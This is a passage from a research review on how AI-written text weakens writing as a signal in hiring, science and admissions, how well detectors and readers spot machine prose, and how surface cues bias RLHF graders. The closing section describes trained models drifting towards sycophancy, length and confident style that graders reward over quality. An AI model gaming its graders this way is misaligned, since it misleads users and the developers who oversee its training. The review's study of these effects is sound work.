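The value of a point fell by almost two-thirds. The value of a standard deviation fell less, by 42%, because scores had become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. Letters still differed, but the differences had become less useful. Letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.9, and among those letters, more time spent was associated with a lower score.

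Hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were still more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but employers could no longer identify them from their letters.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023, the months around the tool's launch. They measured tailoring by how much a letter's wording overlapped with the job description, giving rarer words more weight. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it helped the weakest writers most.

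After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score when choosing whom to call back, but not when choosing whom to hire.

Workers who wrote their own letters also lost out. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters, though some of those may have been written with ChatGPT. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't (51% versus 28%), perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

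The site's own tool may have caused only part of the 52% decline. Every employer on the site saw the change at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. The full decline may also be larger than 52%, because the "before" period starts after ChatGPT's release, and by then the link had begun to weaken in Galdin and Silbert's data.

Estimates of how much employers lost also depend on how researchers measure a good letter. Even before the launch, overlap in wording explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks. But by Galdin and Silbert's richer measure, the best letters once had nearly four times the average chance of success.

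### The same number of hires, but different people

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. They used bids and writing times from before ChatGPT to infer each worker's ability and cost of doing the job, assuming that effort comes more easily to abler workers. Then they removed the letters and let employers choose by price and by what they could see of a worker's record and background.

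| Outcome | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% more often |
| Share of posted jobs that end in a hire | 40.9% → 40.2% |
| Average winning bid | $108 → $103 |
| Workers' total benefit | down 4% |
| Employers' total benefit | up by less than 1% |

Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. The results are compatible because, in the simulation, losing informative letters mainly changes who gets hired. The number of hires per 1,000 posted jobs falls only from 409 to 402, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data. But for every 100 hires the most able fifth of workers got when letters were informative, they get about 81 without them. Employers are barely worse off on average, because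 the less able workers hired instead also tend to charge less.

The results on prices are less consistent. The simulation predicts that winning bids fall by 5%, but Cui and colleagues found no change in the five months after the launch. In Galdin and Silbert's longer data, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, but bids in general fell by about the same proportion, so the loss of signals may not have contributed to the drop.

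The two papers also differ on whether reputation can replace letters. Cui and colleagues think it partly replaced them, which would explain why hiring held steady. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, apart from the letter and the bid, everything employers could see about a worker explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. But they infer ability partly from the effort workers put into letters, so their estimate covers the kind of ability letters could reveal. Reputation may be a better guide to other kinds, such as reliability.

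Settling this would require comparing the quality of work done by people hired before and after letters lost their value. Completion rates are too crude, since a mediocre website counts as finished. The drop in what employers will pay for a good letter has been observed, but the shift towards less able workers has so far only been predicted by a model.

### Recruiters who know who had help

Freelance jobs are short and low-paid, so the experiment in *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, used entry-level jobs at four multinational companies. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters, and a random half of them could use ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

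Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations, a borderline statistically significant result. Weaker letters gained most. Access didn't detectably raise the chance of an interview, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect. The letters improved mainly in their openings and closings, but recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. ChatGPT cut language errors by 39% but made the letters harder to read by using longer words, which may be why recruiters didn't find them any clearer.

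On Spence's account, a good letter should regain its value if the employer knows that the applicant wrote it without help. A second experiment, with 401 recruiters, supports this. Recruiters couldn't tell better than chance which letters came from students with access to ChatGPT. When the researchers told recruiters which letters these were, the recruiters rated strong unaided letters more highly and were more willing to invite the writers to the next stage. Weak and middling letters got about the same ratings whether or not recruiters had this information.

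Investors may face the same difficulty as employers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments on hiring and start-up investing, applicants' access to ChatGPT cut screening accuracy by 4 to 9%.

### Complex prose in research papers

Scientists also use writing as a rough guide to quality. When a paper explains a difficult result precisely, they take it as a sign that its authors were careful and understood the work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing is still such a guide. They used 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three large archives for work that has not yet been peer reviewed.

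They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, reversing its sign so that, like the Flesch–Kincaid grade, it rises with longer sentences and longer words. They measured quality by whether a paper posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. To identify papers written with a language model's help, they compared the words in each abstract with those in human abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them.

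Among papers with no sign of such help, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in all three archives. Among assisted papers, which were more complex on average, it went with a lower chance. The researchers found the same reversal when they measured complexity by syllables per word or by participle clauses (such as "revealing a new pattern"), and when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

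Publication takes time and depends on many things besides merit, so Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. They measured quality by the reviewers' scores and found the same reversal.

They conclude that complex machine prose often hides weak research. That may be right, but there are at least two other explanations. Authors who carefully revise a model's draft may simplify it, in which case complex prose in an assisted paper mostly shows that nobody revised it. Reviewers may also recognise machine prose and mark it down regardless of the quality of the science. Publication decisions and review scores both come from people who have read the prose, so neither can rule out this bias. The five-star ratings on Freelancer.com are a better test in this respect, since employers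 gave them after seeing the finished work.

Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that they analyzed only abstracts, that their method misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, and that researchers who choose to use language models may differ from those who don't. The data end in June 2024, before models could reason at length or carry out research tasks, so the pattern could have changed since.

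*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more recent data, covering 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and the average Reading Ease score fell by 1.28 standard deviations over the five years. Heavily machine-written papers accounted for nearly all of both changes, and the editors rejected almost all of these papers.

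Gartenberg and colleagues treat a low Reading Ease score as a sign of bad writing, while Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as a measure of complexity, which used to be associated with merit. The formula doesn't distinguish careful technical sentences from bloated ones, so that association may have arisen partly because difficult subjects need long words. Both groups found that papers written with help from language models are harder to read.

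### Admissions essays that sound like a machine

When readers lose one cue, they can look for another, such as signs that a machine did the writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied this in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, using 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays, and the programme explicitly banned generative AI from 2023.

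By 2025, 56% of applicants sent at least one essay that a commercial detector classed as mainly machine-written. The detector had flagged almost none before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms can't explain much of that figure. After the release, the essays' grammar, style and clarity improved a lot, while their substance, such as evidence of leadership, improved less.

In 2023 and 2024, each machine-written essay in an application was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap came from other differences between applicants. After adjusting for about 400 features of each application, Isley and colleagues estimated the penalty at 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the typical applicant who used such essays, who submitted between two and three. The penalty rises to 2.6 points per essay when they compare essays of similar quality, which suggests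 that better writing partly offset the penalty for machine style. They can't rule out that differences between applicants not recorded in the files affected these estimates.

The admissions office didn't run essays through a detector, so any penalty for the style had to come from its staff. Five officers judged samples of essays, and their guesses about which were machine-written had an AUC of 0.70. They did better than the recruiters, perhaps because these essays were mostly written by a model, while the students in the recruitment experiment could use ChatGPT as little as they liked.

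The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were machine-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality and the detector's classification. After accounting for suspicion, they found that actual machine authorship made no detectable difference to the ratings. The detector classified about a third of the suspected essays as human-written. An applicant who naturally writes smooth, formal prose may therefore be rated lower because officers mistake it for a machine's.

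### Second-language writers and newcomers

The old cue was also unfair, because it measured command of English as well as ability. Suppose 10 of the 40 able applicants in the earlier example write in a second language, and a tailored letter takes them 5 units of effort instead of 2. Being taken for able is worth only 4 units of effort, so they don't write one. The employer receives 30 applications with letters, all from able people, and 70 without, 10 of them from able people. The table shows the probability the employer should assign to each applicant being able.

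| Applicants | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 30 able, first-language writers | 100% | 40% |
| 10 able, second-language writers | 14% | 40% |
| 60 less able | 14% | 40% |

The tool helps able second-language writers by hiding differences in English, but this also hides differences in ability. It helps the less able ones just as much, so the employer still can't tell the two groups apart.

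A tool that fixes errors without generating the text may do better. Wiles and colleagues tested one on an online job site in 2021, mostly with people whose first language wasn't English. According to Cui and colleagues, the tool made workers more likely to be hired without making employers less satisfied. One would expect this if poor English had been hiding able workers from employers.

Second-language writers have produced more with generative tools. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions started using language models, they posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive. For researchers in English-speaking countries whose names were classed as Caucasian, the rise was 24% to 46%. These are associations, and busy researchers may simply adopt new tools sooner.

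There is less evidence that readers reward writers from outside the main English-speaking countries for using machine writing. Gartenberg and colleagues found that teams from institutions in those other countries gained nothing in review from machine writing and may have been hurt by it. In the admissions data, 69% of international applicants sent a machine-written essay in 2025, compared with 39% of domestic applicants, so any penalty for sounding like a machine would affect a larger share of international applicants.

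Second-language writers can also be disadvantaged when readers judge by things other than prose. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, which would favour established researchers at famous universities. Employers on Freelancer.com already give more weight to reputation, which hurts newcomers who don't have one yet. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. School-leavers and other first-time applicants may have hardly any record at all.

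Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, use a theoretical model to show why employers would be tempted to rely on records alone. A strong application can come from real ability or from skill at producing applications with little effort. To simplify their model, suppose an application's strength is the sum of the two, and the two are unrelated. If both vary equally, half of the variation between applications reflects ability. If applicants differ three times as much in their skill with the tools, only a tenth does. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences in skill keep growing, the hiring rule that best balances the quality of hires against applicants' effort approaches choosing by credentials and work history alone.

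They find that, while the differences are still limited, employers do better to admit people with strong records directly and give some of the others the option of a demanding application than to ignore everyone without a good record. This spares the first group a pointless letter and leaves a few places for people who are more able than their records suggest. The result assumes that skill with the tools is unrelated to ability among people with similar records. That may not hold, since several studies find that language models help weaker writers most.

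## Can style still show that a machine wrote a text, and does that help?

Admissions officers who mark down an essay because it sounds machine-written are judging both that a machine wrote it and that this is a reason to think less of it. The first judgement has become much easier to test since 2024. Researchers now recognise machine text by counting words across many documents, running a classifier on a single document, or asking readers who know how language models write.

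### Counting words across a whole literature

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated how much scientific writing had passed through a model, without trying to say which papers had. They measured word frequencies in papers from before ChatGPT and in text that a model had produced from such papers. Any later month's papers should then be a mixture of the two:

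observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × machine frequency

Here α is the share of sentences that a model substantially changed. Suppose "pivotal" occurs in 1% of human sentences and 9% of machine ones. If it occurs in 3% of this month's sentences, α is (3 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 25%. The real estimate combines the frequencies of many words. On test mixtures with a known α of up to 25%, it was always within 3.5 percentage points of the true value.

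In an analysis of 1.12 million papers, the estimated share of machine writing in abstracts reached 22.5% in computer science by September 2024, compared with 7.7% in mathematics. The computer science estimate was already 2.4% in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, so an estimate of 2% or 3% is not evidence of machine writing.

This method requires a guess about which models scientists use and how they prompt them. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, avoided the guess by borrowing an idea from studies of excess deaths. For 14.4 million biomedical abstracts, they compared the share containing each word in 2024, p, with the share q that the trend from 2021 and 2022 predicted. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. If a model processed a share a of the abstracts, and a share m of those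 contain the word, then

p − q = a(m − q) ≤ a

A word's rise above its trend can't be larger than the share of abstracts that a language model processed. "Potential" was 4.5 percentage points above its trend, so a model had processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. Counting abstracts with any of ten such words, including "crucial" and "insights", raised the minimum to 11%. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) report in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* that the published figure is 13.5%.

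The minimum holds only if people who don't use models kept to the old trend, and some of them may have picked up "crucial" from reading machine text. But the excess words suggest a change in how scientists write rather than in what they study. In the Covid years these words were mostly about the pandemic, while in 2024 nearly all of them were style words.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier on 490,000 English web pages for the Pew Research Center. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of machine writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, but only 10–15% of pages in a sample carry any date, and they may not be typical. The classifier also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false alarms may account for much of the roughly 1% of .edu and .gov pages it flagged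 in early 2026.

The words that suggest a machine wrote a text go out of date. Bestvater and colleagues found that words such as "delve" and "tapestry" were about as common on recent pages in early 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, em dashes doubled and the share of .com pages with signs of machine writing more than doubled. A reader who learned in 2024 to look for "delve" would miss much of what models write now.

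### Judging a single text

An editor who wants to know whether a particular abstract is machine-written needs a detector, because a count across a million abstracts can't identify individual cases. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two kinds. The simpler kind measures how predictable each word is to a language model, on the theory that machines choose likelier words than people do. Commercial detectors such as Pangram are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Pangram's makers pair human texts with closely matching machine texts, so the classifier is less likely to learn topic instead of style. They then search for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it on those.

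Vendors of AI detectors advertise near-perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% accuracy on machine text for Pangram and 99.39% overall for GPTZero. Several tests in 2026 used more recent models. Epoch AI, a research institute, used passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers and passages that three models wrote from a short prompt. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a smaller test of the same kind. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used about 36,000 documents and also tested general-purpose models by simply asking them who had written each text. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram.

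| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted | 1 of 9,687 | about 3% |

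When a test of n texts produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 texts and 0.03% for 9,687. Even so, these false-alarm rates are far below any that the lie detectors achieved.

The results for prompted models are recent. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 was correct 94% of the time on the same sample. Such models also give reasons that match earlier research, citing hedged assertions as a sign of machine prose and precise technical detail as a sign that a person supplied the ideas.

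The false-alarm rate also depends on who wrote the human texts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews earlier work in which detectors often mislabeled the writing of people using English as a second language as machine-written. Epoch AI's texts by well-known authors are a poor test of whether that has changed, and Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false-alarm figures.

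### Rewritten texts and new models

Models wrote all the machine texts in the table from scratch. Many people instead write a text themselves and ask a model to improve it, and detectors perform much worse on these texts.

Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions reduce each of 4,000 abstracts, published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, to its main points and then write a new abstract from them. The new abstracts therefore presented scientists' content in a model's wording. The detector Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled as fully human 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23.

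This was the same Pangram version that missed nothing in Epoch AI's basic test. The abstracts were shorter and more technical, and they came from different models, so rewriting may not be the only reason for the difference. But Desai and colleagues found the same weakness in Fable 5.2, which classified the prose correctly at least 96% of the time in every other category but only 81% when a machine had worded a person's ideas. In the most lightly edited of those texts, a model had altered a median of only 2% of the words.

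To find out why detectors miss some models' text, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models usually caught more than 85%, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Those two models differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI models also missed almost everything by GPT-4, so updating a detector for new models can make it miss text from older ones.

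A journal could run all 23 detectors and flag an abstract if any one of them identified it as machine-written. This method caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Detectors also have trouble with texts that are only partly machine-written. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* reports a test of the detector Turnitin on 81 essays. It flagged none of the human essays, but it consistently misjudged how much of a mixed essay a machine had written. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when they counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as machine use. A "100% AI" label is therefore much stronger evidence than a "33% AI" one, and enforcing a rule that allows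 AI polishing but bans AI generation would require the distinction that detectors are worst at making.

### Readers who know the style

Ordinary readers do little better than guess, as Meng and colleagues found with product reviews. Practice using language models improves their accuracy. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge 300 articles, half of them machine-written. Four readers who rarely or never used models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles in the first batch, but also flagged about half of the human ones. Five who often used models for writing caught 93% of the machine articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

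The inexperienced readers were suspicious of fancy words and a neutral tone. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, and looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Some noticed that people repeat "says", where models tend to write "notes" or "explains".

An editor would take a risk by relying on just one such reader. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles by earlier models but only 17% of those by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound more human. That reader had treated informality as a sign that a person wrote the text. Russell and colleagues also recruited four of the five because they resembled the first reader who did well, so the result shows how well skilled people could detect writing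 by the models of early 2025, but not how common that skill is.

### Imitating one author

A model can also try to write like a particular person. Stylometry has a standard measure for this, Burrows' Delta. It expresses each common word's frequency as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average across all the texts, and then takes the average gap between texts A and B over n words:

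Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(A) − z(B)|

Mikros reports that O'Sullivan (2025) used Delta to compare people's creative writing with models' imitations and found that the two formed separate groups. In Mikros's own study, GPT-4o's imitations of an author resembled one another but remained distinguishable from the author's real work. The gap may be closing, since a study of Japanese texts found a newer OpenAI model closer to human writing than GPT-4o.

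General detectors miss machine text more often when it imitates a particular author's style. When Epoch AI gave models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in that style, the three detectors missed 10–18% of the results, and 24–29% of those in scientific writing.

Training a model on the author's books has a much larger effect. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing programmes, competed with three models at imitating 50 celebrated authors in up to 450 words. The writers then blindly judged pairs of excerpts that did not include their own. The companion study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) ran the excerpts through detectors. In the second condition, GPT-4o had additional training on everything one of 30 living authors had published.

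| | Model given instructions and examples | Model trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts preferred the machine's text | 17% | 62% |
| Pangram flagged the machine's text | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero flagged the machine's text | 91% | 0% |

The familiar machine style therefore looks more like a default than a fixed trait. Before the extra training, the experts tended to reject the texts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, partly because of clichés. After the training, both the clichés and the experts' aversion to texts with high Pangram scores had largely disappeared.

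These results don't contradict O'Sullivan's. Delta compares an imitation with the real author's writing, whereas Pangram checks for signs of any machine, so a text could escape detection by Pangram and still differ measurably from the author's style. The readers also compared the machine's imitations with those of other imitators, never with the authors' own writing. The detectors dated from 2025, and a later version might recognise such texts if trained on enough of them, though there could be a separate model for every author.

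People can also evade detectors by rewording a text or instructing a model to write less like a machine, but how well this works depends heavily on the detector. In Russell and colleagues' tests, such methods defeated several free detectors, while Pangram still detected at least 90% of the articles.

### People start to sound alike

When many people use the same few models to polish their writing, their styles converge. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three older models rewrite Reddit stories and scientific abstracts. Rewriting preserved the meaning but typically cut the variance in writing complexity across texts by 21–50%. In one exception, the variance rose slightly, perhaps by chance, when Llama 3 only corrected the grammar of abstracts.

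They also trained classifiers to infer the author's traits from original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. F1 fell by about 0.06 on average, which is a notable drop when guessing is the baseline.

| Trait | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites | F1 from guessing | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
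| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The mistakes on rewritten texts tended to make their authors seem older, male and Democratic. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Rewriting doesn't make a writer anonymous, however. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 conference, one at a time, with no list of candidates. It identified the reviewer for 55% of them. Paraphrasing the reviews with a model gave only partial protection, because it leaves clues in the content that can identify a reviewer, such as favourite objections and references. The risk is greatest for people who have published a lot online, since accuracy depended on how familiar the model was with the writer.

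### What a correct label says about truth

Suppose a detector never makes a mistake about whether a machine wrote a text. Even if a machine wrote every misleading text, the likelihood ratio of a "machine-written" label, as evidence that a text is misleading, would be only one divided by the share of honest texts that a machine wrote. The table assumes that 10% of all texts are misleading.

| Honest texts that a machine wrote | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible chance that a labelled text is misleading |
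|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 92% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 35% | 2.9 | 24% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |

A machine label could be a serious warning when almost no honest writer used a model. If 35% do, which is Pew's figure for recent dated pages of every kind, the label can't raise the chance that a text is deceptive to even one in four. If dishonest writers use models exactly as often as honest ones, the label doesn't change that chance at all. A better detector can't help, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues similarly found that their detector was much better at spotting machine text than false text.

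The strongest reason to keep some suspicion is that models make things up. Kobak and colleagues mention invented references, and the models that Desai and colleagues tested detected invented sources and quotations in Gemini's news articles. But Gemini had received only a topic and a length, so it had no real quotations to use, unlike a model given a reporter's interview notes. A machine label is a good reason to check a text's references and quotations, but it doesn't show that they are false.

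### The disputes over published essays

In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the Treasury's interventions in the bond market. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Pangram scored the piece 100% AI and that Druckenmiller confirmed using AI, which he compared to using a calculator for maths. The label was correct, but it did not show whether his criticism of the Treasury was sound. Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, defended publishing the piece, arguing that what matters is whether the argument is the author's own and whether the author has the standing to make it.

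Albergotti ran Pangram on 310 guest columns from three leading American newspapers. It labelled 10 as AI and another 40 as partly AI. False alarms are unlikely to explain the 10, because even a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, the highest compatible with Epoch AI's test, would produce only about two. The 40 are less certain because they depend on the weaker "mixed" verdicts.

One of the ten was by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, who told Albergotti that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine some arguments and check the grammar. Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native speakers. The score can't show how much of the thinking was his. Desai and colleagues ask models to judge ideas separately from prose, but whether an idea came from a person or a machine doesn't determine whether it is right.

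A detector's score can also draw attention away from a text's argument. Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, wrote that some of her calculus students couldn't do middle-school maths. The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* reports that Pangram rated her article about 33% AI, and that the debate then moved to how she had written it. She said she had used AI to help edit it. Analysing her prose can't show whether she was right about her students.

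Verdicts on individual writers were not always stable either. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, quotes a critic who found that Pangram classified one article as 100% AI, while a research database built with the same detector listed it as mixed. Jenna Russell, lead author on the research, replied that her team reports aggregate trends and accuses nobody. Some accusations don't rely on a detector at all. Futurism describes readers who suspected AI use in a personal essay in the *New York Times* purely because of how it sounded, and nothing was proven.

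### When the label does help

A machine label is useful when the dispute is about who wrote the text. The *New York Times* bans AI from the drafting of guest essays, so a correct label on one shows that the writer broke the rule, even if every sentence is accurate. The same applies to a writing prize or an exam. In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to one of its tracks after screening them with Pangram, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. That was 18.4% of the total, which implies about 970 submissions. At the highest false-alarm rate they give for Pangram, 0.11%, the screening would have flagged about one fully human paper. This estimate assumes that the submissions resemble PNAS abstracts, and a wrongly flagged author would still need a way to appeal.

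Detecting machine writing can also help expose impersonation. If someone publishes a letter as the unaided work of a dead novelist, showing that a machine wrote it proves the attribution false. With a living person, machine writing is weaker evidence of impersonation, because a real colleague may have asked a model to write an email. Comparing the text with the supposed author's earlier writing tests the attribution more directly, though a model trained on that writing might pass.

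Labels are most informative about groups of accounts that supposedly belong to unrelated people. If 35% of genuine customers write reviews with a model, one labelled review is unremarkable, but the chance that 20 independent customers would all do so is 0.35²⁰, less than one in a billion. Real customers aren't fully independent, since a shop might recommend the same writing tool to all of them. Such a cluster is still a good reason to investigate whether the customers exist, though the product could be as good as the reviews say.

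## Do surface cues mislead the people and models that grade AI answers?

Graders also judge AI-written text while developers are still building the language model. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as those people would. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In many projects, another language model, called a model judge, does some or all of the grading. Public leaderboards also rank finished systems by comparing pairs of answers.

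An editor who is too easily impressed by confident prose may accept one bad article, but a grader with the same weakness trains the model to write confident prose for everyone who uses it.

### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one the grader scores highest. Quality and style vary independently across the answers, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer's score is the sum of its quality and style.

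The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.5. Quality and style contribute equally to the spread in scores, so on average each supplies half of that, or about 1.25.

| Weight of style in the score | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in style |
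|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

A developer who looks only at the score would think the last grader had produced the most progress, when it produced the least.

Quality still rises in every row, so a preference for style doesn't by itself make answers worse. Quality falls only if answers with better style tend to have lower quality. For example, if style and quality have a correlation of −0.6 and style counts twice as much as quality, the winning answer's quality is on average 0.22 below that of an answer picked at random.

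The loss is also larger when the answers are about equally good. If quality varies only a quarter as much as style and the grader gives both equal weight, choosing the highest-scored of 16 answers raises quality by 0.11, compared with 0.44 for a perfect grader. This matters because developers often compare several answers from the same model to the same question.

RLHF applies this pressure over many rounds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives mathematically when a bias in people's preferences makes a trained model drift in the same direction, using excessive agreement with the user as its example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer answers in the preference data.

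### What people reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used models that are now old, but its experiment separates tone from accuracy unusually well. Hidden instructions made the models answer authoritatively or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 1,500 answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers themselves carefully checked a subset of the answers to estimate the true error rates.

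Crowdworkers missed factual errors in all kinds of answers, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found that they contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but the correlation alone doesn't show that tone caused the high scores, since good answers may come across as more assertive.

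Marking errors separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers marked more of the facts in an answer as wrong when it appeared next to the wrong question, even though the facts were unchanged. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

Ordinary users show similar tastes when they vote. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly these votes favor various traits, with negative numbers for traits voters tend to reject.

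| Trait of the answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Voters reward correctness, but their choices are more strongly linked to layout and length. One likely reason is that anyone can see a bulleted list, while checking a fact takes time or knowledge.

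Citations make an answer easier to check only if someone follows them. *Search Arena* (2025) fitted a statistical model to votes on answers from systems that search the web. Citations that supported the claim next to them raised an answer's chance of winning, with a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much, with a coefficient of 0.27. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that people comparing answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations overall, though more diverse ones.

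### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the main experiment on length, the explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words in the long version and 24 to 34 in the short one. A third version had no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

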